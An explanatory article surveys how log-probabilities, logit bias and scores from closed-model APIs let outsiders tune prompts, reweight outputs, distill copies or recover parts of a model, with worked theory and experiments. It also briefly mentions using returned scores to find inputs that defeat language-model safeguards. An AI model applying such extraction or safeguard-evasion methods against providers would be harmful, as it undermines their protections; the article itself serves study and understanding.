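# How far log-probabilities and scores let outsiders fine-tune closed AI models

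## What an API returns and what fine-tuning from outside can mean

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are private to the company that built it. Outsiders can use the model only through the provider's service, usually an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a request and receive the model's output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to language models this way, and each decides what a request returns. A chat request returns text, but some APIs also return numbers, such as the probability the model gave each word, a list of numbers that represents a document, or a score for how good or how harmful a reply is. Developers use these numbers to measure confidence, to search and to test. Outsiders can also use them to learn about the model itself, and then adapt it to a new task or train a copy, which gives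 providers a reason to limit access to them.

Fine-tuning normally means changing a model's weights by further training. Outsiders cannot do that to a closed model, so "fine-tuning from outside" now refers to several different projects, which need different outputs from the API.

### From prompt to probabilities to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with a vocabulary of four words; three are enough. Suppose the prompt is "I would like a cup of" and the only tokens are *tea*, *coffee* and *water*, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides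 by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. *Tea* therefore gets a probability of about 0.665, *coffee* 0.245 and *water* 0.090.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of such a probability. Here the logprobs are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, each equal to the logit minus 2.408, the logarithm of the total. Log-probabilities therefore preserve the differences between the logits but not their common offset. That offset has no effect on the model's behaviour, since adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

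The software then picks a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before the softmax, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature; at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *tea* rises to 0.867. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next position. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

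Some APIs let the user adjust the logits as well as see the result. The logit bias setting adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens before the draw. Adding 2 to the logit of *water* ties it with *tea* at a probability of about 0.42 and lowers *coffee* to 0.16. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, lists permitted values from −100 to 100, and the extremes effectively ban a token or force it. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) calls logit bias write access to the distribution and returned probabilities read access.

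### What the user gets to see

The same moment in the tea example looks quite different under different kinds of access.

| Output | What the user receives | What the user does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | "tea" | the fact that *coffee* had a chance of about one in four |
| Top-2 log-probabilities | *tea* −0.408, *coffee* −1.408 | a score for any other token |
| Full logits | 2, 1, 0 | the weights and internal values behind them |
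| Embedding | a list of numbers that represents the sentence | the next-token probabilities |
| Reward score | one number that rates the finished reply | any account of which words earned it |

If an API returns only text, a user can still approximate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the replies. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this fallback for closed models. It takes many queries. A hundred replies would typically put the share of *tea* within about five percentage points of the truth, and a token with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in a million replies.

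Top-k log-probabilities cover only the k most likely tokens at each position, and OpenAI caps k at 20. In OpenAI's sample response, the first token is "Hello", with a log-probability of −0.317 (a probability of about 0.728), and the runner-up is "Hi", at −1.319 (about 0.267). All other tokens share the remaining half a percent. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, call this remainder the hidden tail mass and distinguish two cases. If the API returns true log-probabilities, the user can calculate the size of the tail but not how it is divided among tokens. If the API returns raw logits for the top k, the user cannot calculate even the size, because the total that softmax divides by is unknown. In both cases, no unseen token can score higher than the lowest one on the list.

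Full logits would remove all uncertainty about the model's next-token probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) noted that its authors knew of no production model whose API returned full logits.

The outputs described so far can be ranked by how much they reveal, since anyone with the full logits can work out the top-k list and also sample text. Embeddings and reward scores do not fit into this ranking. An embedding may contain many numbers, but they describe a text as a whole, for search and comparison, and do not directly indicate which token comes next. A reward score is a single number from a reward model (a network trained to rate replies), a classifier or a language model asked to grade. OpenAI's chat API can attach classifier scores, one per category of harmful content, to both the request and the reply. A single score reveals very little about a model, but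 it may be what someone needs to get higher-rated replies.

Papers use "black-box" inconsistently, so readers can't tell from the label which outputs a method needs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" only for access to inputs and outputs, "grey-box" for access that includes sampling probabilities, and "white-box" for full access to weights and gradients. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) classes access to token probabilities as white-box. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, call a model black-box even though their method requires its logits.

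### Scores on generated text and on supplied text

A log-probability belongs to a particular piece of text, and it makes a large difference whether the model or the user wrote that text. When the model generates a reply, the API can report how probable each token was. OpenAI's setting covers only these output tokens. A user may instead want to submit a finished sentence and get the probability the model assigns to each token in it.

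Suppose a user wants the model's scores for "I would like a cup of water with lemon", but the model writes *tea* instead of *water*. The API then returns scores for the *tea* sentence. *Water* may appear in the top-k list at that position, but the API returns no score for "with lemon" after *water* because the model never generated that continuation.

Scoring supplied text is no harder for the provider than generating text, because the network processes all of it in one pass and produces no new words. But outsiders can get these scores only if the API offers them. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, which documents software for running models on one's own server, has separate settings for the log-probabilities of generated tokens and prompt tokens. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes closed APIs that provide log-probabilities only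 for generated tokens. This also affects researchers who test models, because one standard way of marking a multiple-choice question is to compare the log-probabilities of the given answers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) links the growing use of tests based on generated text to APIs that withhold or limit such scores.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Jurafsky and Martin define fine-tuning as taking a fully pretrained model and adapting some or all of its parameters, or weights, to new data. It uses the same procedure as the original training. Suppose the new data continues "I would like a cup of" with *water*, and the model gave *water* a probability of 0.090. The loss, a measure of the error, is the negative of that word's log-probability, 2.408. The backpropagation algorithm then computes for every weight how much the loss would change if that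 weight rose slightly. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over many examples.

An outsider who has the full probabilities can compute the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. It is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token, which gives 0.665 for *tea*, 0.245 for *coffee* and −0.910 for *water*, the correct token. Working back from the logits to the weights requires the weights themselves and the network's internal values for that input, and an API returns neither. In *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) likewise describe API users as unable to see internal representations or propagate gradients through the model.

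Nor would the gradient be enough. Somebody has to write the new values into the weights, and only the weight holder can. No returned score, however detailed, changes the provider's model. Prompting does not change it either; a prompt alters the input and the network's passing internal state, and the weights are the same afterwards. (Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but then the provider runs the training and keeps the weights.)

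### Four substitutes

The most modest substitute for fine-tuning is to search for a better prompt. The user varies the input and keeps whatever improves the results, leaving the model unchanged. Text replies are enough for this if the user can mark them right or wrong. The log-probability of the desired answer is a more sensitive measure, because it can rise from −2.4 to −2.1 while the visible reply stays wrong. A reward score can serve the same purpose when there is no single right answer. Gradient estimation means using such changes to infer how to adjust the input, without seeing the model's internals. The name can mislead, because the gradient here is with respect to the input, not the weights.

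Prompts in this literature come in two forms. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) adjusts a prompt made of ordinary tokens, which any API accepts. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) adjusts a continuous or "soft" prompt, a string of numbers that is placed before the text and need not correspond to any words. Continuous values are easier to tune than words, but the service has to accept them as input, and OpenAI's chat API takes only text, images, audio and files.

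Output reweighting leaves both the prompt and the closed model alone and changes the probabilities on their way out. In the scheme of Hiranandani and colleagues, the user trains a small model that gives its own probability to every token. At each step the two models' probabilities are multiplied token by token and rescaled to add up to one:

$$p = \frac{b \odot r}{\lVert b \odot r \rVert_1}$$

where *b* comes from the closed model and *r* from the user's. If the small model gives *tea*, *coffee* and *water* 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the combined probabilities are about 0.37, 0.27 and 0.35, so *water* has climbed from a remote third to near the top. Since multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logarithms, the small model in effect supplies a logit bias that it works out afresh at every position. The formula calls for the closed model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Training the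 small model also calls for scores on supplied text, because both models have to rate the same example sentences. And the user never becomes independent of the provider: without the closed model's probabilities at each step there is nothing to reweight.

Training a copy does bring independence. In distillation, a student model that the outsider controls learns from the outputs of a teacher, here the closed model. The student's weights change by ordinary fine-tuning, which is possible because the outsider holds them. With text access the student trains on the teacher's replies, and on its reasoning traces (the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer) where the provider shows them. With full probabilities the student can match the teacher's whole distribution at each position, as *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) sets out. The usual measure of mismatch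 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

with *p* for the teacher and *q* for the student. A student that gave our three drinks a third each would be at 0.266, and a perfect match is zero.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that text sampled from a teacher model is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on enough of it pursues, in principle, the same objective as training on the teacher's probabilities. Probabilities give more information per token. In the post's own method, the student writes text and the teacher scores each token, which requires an API that can score supplied text and not only its own output.

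A common measure of a copy is capability recovery, the share of the teacher's advantage over the base model that the student acquires. If the base model scores 40 on a test, the teacher 80 and the student 70, recovery is 75%. Because recovery measures performance, a student can do well on it without closely matching the teacher's probabilities.

Unlike the other methods, recovering some of the parameters does not adapt the model by itself. The last step in a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a matrix of weights to produce the logits, so exact logits contain information about that matrix. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* covers APIs that return full logits and APIs that combine top-k log-probabilities with logit bias. An outsider who recovers the final matrix still lacks every layer before it, and could not run the model, let alone fine-tune it.

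### What each kind of evidence can establish

Proofs support the broadest conclusions, since a theorem can show that no method, even one not yet invented, could extract certain information from a given output. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and some assumptions, such as exact, unlimited access to probabilities, may not be true of any commercial service.

Most experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, as stand-ins for closed ones. The researcher tries the method using only what an API would return, then compares the result with the real gradient, the teacher's full distribution, or what ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved. Being able to make this comparison is a great advantage, but the simulated API can return more than any real one does. Hiranandani and colleagues argue that providers should release logits that, by their own account, commercial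 models do not currently provide.

Tests on commercial APIs are subject to the actual caps, rounding and prices. However, testers cannot see inside the model, so they may need the provider to confirm an answer. A result can also stop holding as soon as the provider changes the interface.

Reports of distillation campaigns come from the providers, who alone can see the traffic across their accounts. These reports are stronger evidence of what people attempt, and at what scale, than of what the attempts achieve, because a provider sees the requests but not the training run that follows, and it has an interest in how the campaign is portrayed.

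Documentation records what a provider offered on a given date. But OpenAI warns that support for its settings can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, so a given model may not return log-probabilities even if the API reference lists `logprobs`.

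## Theory: how much of a model its probabilities reveal

The final layer of a language model outputs far more numbers than it receives. It takes a hidden vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers that represents the text so far, and computes a logit for each of 100,000 or more tokens. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 1,024 hidden numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Each token has its own fixed list of 1,024 weights, and the model computes the token's logit by multiplying each hidden number by the matching weight and adding the results. Because all the logits are computed from so few numbers, they cannot all vary independently. Much of the theory about what an API reveals starts from this fact.

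### The softmax bottleneck

In a model with only two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, the logits for the three drinks from the earlier example might be *a* for *tea*, *b* for *coffee* and *a* − 2*b* for *water*. A prompt that produces *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, as before. Another that produces *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 gives 3, 1 and 1. For every prompt, the logit for *water* equals the logit for *tea* minus twice the logit for *coffee*. On a three-dimensional plot, all the model's logit vectors would lie on one plane, and anyone who knew the plane could work out the third logit from the other two.

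The probabilities of the three drinks are still unrestricted. They must add up to one, so only two can vary freely, and two hidden numbers are enough for that. Adding a fourth token, *juice*, with the logit *a* + *b* introduces a restriction. *Juice* is then e^*b* times as likely as *tea*, and *tea* is e^(2*b*) times as likely as *water*. So after any prompt that makes *juice* twice as likely as *tea*, *tea* must be four times as likely as *water*. If real customers order in other proportions, no values of *a* and *b* will reproduce those proportions.

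*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved the general version. Imagine a table of the language's true log-probabilities, with a row for every context and a column for every token. Its rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. If a model has fewer hidden values than the rank minus one, it must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context. (The "minus one" is why two hidden values were enough for three drinks.) The paper also hypothesised that natural language has a high rank, in which case the bottleneck would limit how well language models can do.

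The same restriction gives outsiders information about the model. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that a table of logit vectors, one row per prompt, has a rank no greater than the number of hidden values, however many prompts it covers. Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts a single number from every logit in a row (*Lost in Backpropagation*, 2026), which can raise the rank by at most one. In a table of full log-probabilities for 5,000 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, no more than 1,025 rows could be independent. The table would therefore reveal the model's hidden size. The same linear relationship underlies the parameter recovery in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

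But the pattern reflects only the final layer, which determines the combinations of logits that can occur. The pattern doesn't show which combination a given prompt produces, because that depends on all the earlier layers. The rank limit also holds exactly only in exact arithmetic. If the API rounds its numbers, the table is only approximately low-rank, and how close it comes depends on the rounding.

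### Why the top of the list is hardly restricted

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) looked only at a model's most likely tokens and found that the bottleneck distorts their probabilities little. They proved that even a final layer with random weights can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of top tokens, and their experiments on random and trained weights agreed. They also derived an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained final layer can specify.

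According to *Lost in Backpropagation*, a model needs only two hidden numbers to pick out the most likely token and set its probability as precisely as one likes. If the tokens' weights are arranged as points around a circle, a hidden vector that points straight at one token gives it the highest logit, and lengthening the vector pushes that token's probability towards one. With only two numbers, however, the model cannot also control the probabilities of all the other tokens.

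Suppose the next token is equally likely to be any of k tokens and cannot be anything else. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) proved that 2k hidden numbers are enough to represent every such distribution. By that measure, the 1,024 hidden numbers of Qwen3-0.6B could represent any choice among 512 equally likely tokens. The result assumes that the earlier layers can produce ideal hidden vectors. If the vectors are slightly off, the number required is still proportional to k, but with an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of vocabulary size to k.

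APIs return only the top of the list. OpenAI's cap of 20 log-probabilities per position is far below 512, so the 20 visible values can take almost any combination, and the bottleneck lets them reveal little about the tokens left out. Even someone who knew the final layer exactly would have only about 20 equations for 1,024 unknown hidden numbers. In the toy model, the probabilities of *juice* and *tea* were enough to fix the ratio of *tea* to *water*, but a single top-20 list from a real model is far from enough to fix such ratios for the tokens left out.

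### What a top-k list leaves uncertain

Nie and colleagues measured how much one such list leaves open by considering every distribution that would have produced it and taking the largest distance between any two of them. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that share no tokens.

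Suppose a model's vocabulary has five tokens and the API reveals the top two, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25. If the API reports them as true log-probabilities, the other three tokens must share the remaining 0.15. One possible distribution gives all of it to the third token and another gives all of it to the fourth, so the two are 0.15 apart. No two distributions that match the revealed values can be further apart than this hidden total.

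In a small vocabulary, the largest possible distance between two candidates can be less than the total hidden probability, because no hidden token can be more probable than the least probable revealed one. If the revealed probabilities were 0.40 and 0.20 and three tokens were hidden, the remaining 0.40 would have to cover at least two of those three. Any two candidates would then overlap, and the largest distance between them would be 0.20. With over 100,000 hidden tokens, two candidates can avoid overlapping, so the largest distance equals the hidden total.

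With raw logits, the user does not even know the hidden tokens' total probability. From the two scores in the example, the user can tell only that the first token is 2.4 times as likely as the second, and that no hidden token is more likely than the second. The three hidden tokens could have a combined probability close to zero, or each could be as likely as the second token, which would reduce the first token's probability to 0.375.

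| What the API returns for the top two | One possible distribution | The one furthest from it | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.25, 0, 0.15, 0 | 0.15 |
| Raw logits | 0.706, 0.294, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375, then 0.156 for each of the other four | 0.47 |

The general formula for the raw-logit case is

$$U = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{t}}{Z + (V-K)\,e^{t}}$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, *K* the number of revealed tokens, *t* the smallest revealed logit and *Z* the sum of the exponentials of the revealed logits. In the example the exponentials are in the proportion 0.60 to 0.25, so *U* is 3 × 0.25 divided by 0.85 + 3 × 0.25, or about 0.47. Any common factor cancels out. The formula compares the two extremes, one in which the hidden tokens have no probability and one in which they all tie with the lowest revealed token. The proof that no other pair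 lies further apart is short. The revealed tokens keep the same proportions to each other in every candidate, so two candidates can differ by at most the larger of their hidden totals, and *U* is the largest hidden total possible.

With a real vocabulary, the gap between the two cases is large. If a top-20 list covers 99% of the probability and the twentieth token has a probability of one in ten thousand, the uncertainty with log-probabilities is the hidden probability, 0.01. With raw logits, the user has to allow for 151,916 hidden tokens that might each be as likely as the twentieth, so *U* is 0.94. Nie and colleagues computed both quantities at 3,200 positions for a version of Qwen3-0.6B that they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. With 20 tokens revealed, the hidden probability averaged 0.176 and *U* averaged 0.908. Revealing 100 tokens lowered *U* only to 0.809. For Llama-3.2-1B,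 a small open model from Meta, *U* was 0.942 at 20 tokens.

The smaller figure applies to an API that returns log-probabilities, such as OpenAI's. It can be tiny at a position where the model is confident, as in OpenAI's sample response. No working language model would come near the worst case of 0.908, which would require over 150,000 tokens to tie for twentieth place.

An outsider may also have a good idea of what the hidden part looks like. If the closed model is a fine-tuned version of a known open one, it might be reasonable to assume that fine-tuning has not raised any hidden token's logit by more than some margin. In the Qwen3 experiment, assuming a margin of 1 reduced the average uncertainty for raw logits from 0.908 to 0.492, and assuming a margin of 5 reduced it to 0.752. However, an outsider cannot check the assumption from the list alone, and Nie and colleagues found that heavy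 fine-tuning had exceeded even the margin of 5 at 21% of positions.

The same approach gives a lower bound on the worst-case error from guessing. Anyone reconstructing the five-token distribution from raw logits has to choose how much probability to set aside for the hidden tokens. Too little increases the error if those tokens turn out to be likely, and too much increases it if they don't. The best compromise between the two extremes is to set aside about 0.19, which leaves a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.21 in either case. At the average uncertainty for Qwen3 with 20 tokens, the corresponding bound is 0.538 per token, roughly twice the mismatch of the earlier student that gave all three drinks a third each. The true worst case may be higher, because distributions between the two extremes can be harder to guess. Its exact value at such high uncertainty is an open problem.

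These theorems concern one position at a time. Nie and colleagues extended them to many positions, but only for cases where the user fixes all the prompts in advance and the answer at one position carries no information about the hidden tokens at another. Under these strong conditions, more queries do not reduce the average uncertainty. Real positions are related, since the same weights produce every answer and the bottleneck ties full logit vectors together. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that rounding or deliberate noise would change the calculations.

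### Logit rank

The softmax bottleneck concerns only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, asked whether something similar holds for longer stretches of text. They considered a much larger table, in which each row stands for a history, such as "I would like a cup of", and each column for a future together with a next token, such as "tea with" followed by *milk*. The entry for this row and column is the model's score for *milk* after "I would like a cup of tea with". A row with enough columns contains everything needed to generate continuations of that history, token by token.

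Each score in the table is a log-probability minus the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. The log-probabilities for *tea*, *coffee* and *water* were −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which average −1.408, so their entries would be 1, 0 and −1. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d, whichever histories and futures are chosen. Every row is then a mixture of the rows for at most d histories.

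If a model has a low logit rank, a far simpler machine can reproduce it. The machine carries d numbers from one step to the next. After each token, it multiplies them by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, then feeds the result through a linear layer and softmax to get the next probabilities. Golowich and colleagues proved that a model has logit rank at most d exactly when a machine of this kind with d numbers can express it.

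No real model fits the definition exactly, so the researchers tested how well a low rank approximates one. They built parts of the table for a range of open models, with up to 10,000 histories and as many futures. Even these parts were too big to store in full, so they kept only 50 tokens for each future. They then measured how quickly the contribution of each further independent direction shrinks. For OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the contribution of the *i*-th direction was roughly proportional to *i* to the power −0.536. If the decline is steeper than a power of −0.5, as it is here, some fixed rank achieves any given accuracy however large the table becomes, whereas with a slower decline the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. A smaller OLMo model had a slower decline before training, with an exponent of −0.374, so the model acquires the structure through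 training. The researchers also show that the structure does not follow from the softmax bottleneck.

That margin is thin, though, for a claim about tables too large for anyone to build, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The evidence for the whole table is that the exponent stayed about the same as the researchers enlarged the parts. This is encouraging, but it is still an extrapolation.

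### Learning a model from its logits

Six weeks later, the same three researchers proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) that an algorithm can learn any model of approximately low logit rank in polynomial time if it can query the model's logits. The algorithm may submit any sequence of tokens, and for each it receives the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. After learning the model, it can generate text with a distribution close to the original's without further access.

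Samples of text alone would not be enough for such a guarantee. Even a model of logit rank 2 can produce strings of zeros and ones in which the last digit records, with occasional random errors, whether a secret selection of the earlier digits contains an odd number of ones. Computer scientists widely believe that recovering the secret selection from examples takes an infeasible amount of time. Queries avoid this problem because they let the learner choose the inputs. The proof that the learner will finish relies on counting the provisional copy's wrong predictions. Each one reveals a direction that the copy had not accounted for, and in a model of rank d there can be only about d such errors at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

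"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities involved, such as the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary. Computer scientists contrast this with exponential growth, which soon puts a problem out of reach. But a fixed power can be a high one. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the theorem's bound on the number of queries is

$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^{4}\, V^{4}}{\varepsilon^{4}}$$

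where *T* is the length of the text in tokens, *d* the logit rank, *V* the vocabulary size and *ε* the permitted total variation distance. For texts of 100 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a distance of 0.1, this comes to 10⁶² queries. In a companion theorem in the same paper the vocabulary enters only to the first power, which would reduce the figure to 10⁴⁷. A billion queries a second since the Big Bang would amount to less than 10²⁷.

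Bounds like these are what the proof can guarantee, and an algorithm often needs far less in practice. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of their algorithm on a tiny open model that writes children's stories. The copy, with a rank of 4,000, produced readable if shaky prose ("One day was a little girl"). This suggests the method is more than a theoretical result, but it isn't evidence about models many thousands of times larger.

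A more serious gap is how accurate the low-rank approximation must be. The theorem gives a guarantee only if the error of a rank-d approximation is below about d to the power −9.5. In the authors' measurements on a small OLMo model, the error fell roughly as d to the power −0.1. At a rank of 1,000, d to the power −9.5 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, while d to the power −0.1 is about 0.5. At the measured rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. The current theorem therefore guarantees nothing for the models the authors measured, and they list this gap first among their open questions. I expect later proofs to improve on the exponents, but they have a very large gap to close.

 

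The theorem also assumes access to full logits. The paper that proves it describes logit queries as a format "supported by many APIs", but Nie and colleagues object that production services typically return only the top 5 or 20 log-probabilities. The objection looks right for commercial models, since *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports no known production service that returned full logits. The theorem tolerates errors in the logits only if they are as small as the departures from low rank that it allows, and ordinary rounding could easily exceed that limit.

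The algorithm also gives the outsider less than a stolen model would. It stores scores for a selection of histories and computes new probabilities from them, without recovering the original weights. Its guarantee covers the distribution of text as a whole, so its probabilities could be badly wrong on a prompt that the original model would rarely produce itself and still be within the promised bound.

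### Between top-20 lists and full logits

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the outsider sees. Nie and colleagues analyse a short list at a single position and find uncertainty that no algorithm can remove. Golowich and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can learn nearly everything when it gets complete lists for any text the learner chooses to submit. A customer of a commercial API may have something in between, with many short lists for prompts chosen in light of earlier answers.

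Neither theorem settles that case. The learning proof does not apply directly, because each entry in its table depends on the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. A top-20 list doesn't include enough information to calculate that average, so it can't be used to compute even one entry exactly.

Top-k limits also remove many of the scores for very unlikely continuations, where much of the structure that the proof exploits is found. Two unrelated histories, such as the opening of a recipe and the opening of a court judgment, have almost no likely continuations in common, so a table of plain probabilities would show no connection between their rows. Golowich and colleagues give this as the reason why language models are not close to low rank in probabilities, even though they are in logits. Logarithms preserve the differences between very unlikely continuations.

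Text samples are a poor substitute for log-probabilities. If *water* has a probability of one in a billion after one prompt and one in a trillion after another, a million replies to each will almost certainly not contain the word, yet its log-probabilities differ by 6.9. Golowich and colleagues show that repeated sampling can replace logit queries if every centred logit is between −λ and λ, but the number of samples grows with e^(2λ). When λ is 10, that factor alone is about 500 million for each logit query. They leave open whether any algorithm could work from ordinary samples in polynomial time. Finding one would also solve what appears to be an open problem about learning a class of yes-or-no functions, which suggests that it will be hard.

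No one has shown that short lists are safe, either. Nie and colleagues say an outsider might get past their limits by using adaptive queries, low-rank structure or generated text, and they do not formally analyze adaptive queries. Their theorems also concern uncertainty about probabilities, but in their experiments a student trained on the teacher's written answers acquired nearly all of the teacher's skill in mathematics without seeing any probabilities.

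## Experiments on estimating gradients and tuning prompts from scores

The most ambitious use of returned scores is to copy a whole model. A more modest use is to find which small change to an input would improve the result. Outsiders cannot run backpropagation on a closed model, but they can change the input, request a new score and see whether it went up or down.

### Estimating a gradient from two scores

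Suppose a score depends on two adjustable numbers, *x* and *y*, and lower is better. The formula is *x*² + 2*y*², but the outsider doesn't know this and can only submit values and read the results. At *x* = 3 and *y* = 1, the score is 11. Raising *x* by 0.01 changes it to 11.0601, so the slope in *x* is about 0.0601 ÷ 0.01, or 6.01. Raising *y* by 0.01 instead changes it to 11.0402, a slope of 4.02. The exact slopes are 6 and 4. If the outsider lowers each number by a tenth of its estimated slope, the score falls from 11 to about 6.5.

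The textbook method changes all the numbers at once, in a random direction. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, write the estimate as

$$g = \frac{F(\theta + uz) - F(\theta)}{u}\, z$$

where *θ* is the list of adjustable numbers, *z* the random direction, *u* a small step and *F* the score. The fraction is the slope along the chosen direction, and multiplying it by *z* turns it back into a list with one entry per number. In the example, the direction (1, 1) leads to a score of 11.1003 and an estimate of (10.03, 10.03). The direction (1, −1) leads to 11.0203 and an estimate of (2.03, −2.03). Neither is close to the true gradient, (6, 4), but their average is (6.03, 4.00).

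The method depends on small differences between scores. If the service rounded to one decimal place, the score for (1, −1) would be 11.0 and the slope in that direction would appear to be zero. A text reply is even coarser, because most small changes leave it unchanged.

### Why more adjustable numbers cost more

Each pair of scores gives the slope in a single direction. Two directions were enough for two numbers, but with 1,000 numbers a single estimate is mostly noise. Its squared length averages about *d* times that of the true gradient, where *d* is how many numbers are being adjusted. (The two estimates above have squared lengths of about 201 and 8, which average 105, compared with 52 for the true gradient.) The search has to take smaller steps so that the noise can cancel out, and therefore needs more steps.

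For convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading dips, Duchi and colleagues proved that using scores instead of true gradients makes the error after a given number of steps larger by a factor of roughly √*d*. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, reaching the same accuracy takes about *d* times as many. They also proved that no method restricted to such scores can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) derives a bound for smooth losses that also gets worse as *d* grows. Averaging over more random directions at each step improves the bound but requires more queries. Backpropagation avoids this problem because one backward pass computes every slope.

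In practice, the number of queries needed can be much lower than the worst case. *DPZero* (2023) calls the dependence on *d* inevitable unless the problem has some additional structure. Most practical methods rely on such structure, commonly by assuming that only a few directions have much effect on the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* cautions that it is hard to check whether the number of important directions stays the same as models grow.

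### What an outsider can adjust

The formula uses the score at *θ* + *uz*, so whoever applies it must be able to change *θ*. *DPZero* uses estimated gradients to fine-tune a language model's weights, which only someone who holds the weights can do. With a closed model, *θ* has to be the prompt or a small component outside the model.

Such a component can be as simple as a fixed list of logit biases. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned this list from scored replies. The component can also be a smaller model. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a frozen large model's logits to train a small model that corrects the large model's predictions, raising average accuracy from 55.92% to 86.85%. Because the outsider owns the small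 model, they can compute its gradients with ordinary backpropagation instead of estimating them.

### Origins in attacks on image classifiers

Some of the early work on estimating gradients through closed neural networks came from researchers trying to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that one full gradient estimate for the classifier Inception-v3 would take 536,406 evaluations of the model, two for each of the 268,203 numbers in an input image. They therefore updated only a small batch of pixels at a time.

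A year later, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how many queries an attack needs depending on what the classifier returns. The median attack took 11,550 queries with probabilities for every class, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. Attacks without any scores therefore still worked, but took more than 200 times as many queries as attacks with all the probabilities. Each setting used a different algorithm, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the scores. Ilyas and colleagues also successfully attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a few top classes. Researchers have since used returned scores, including the losses that fine-tuning services report, to search for inputs that defeat language models' safeguards.

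This method suits images because a pixel's brightness can be changed by a tiny amount. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so researchers who wanted to tune prompts for language models had to either replace the words with numbers or find another way to search.

### Black-Box Tuning

Sun and colleagues tuned a soft prompt, which is made of numbers instead of words. Their method, Black-Box Tuning, places the prompt in front of the text and adjusts it using only the scores the model returns. They tested it on RoBERTa-large, an open model that fills in missing words. To classify a film review, for example, the model compares *great* and *bad* as completions of "It was ...".

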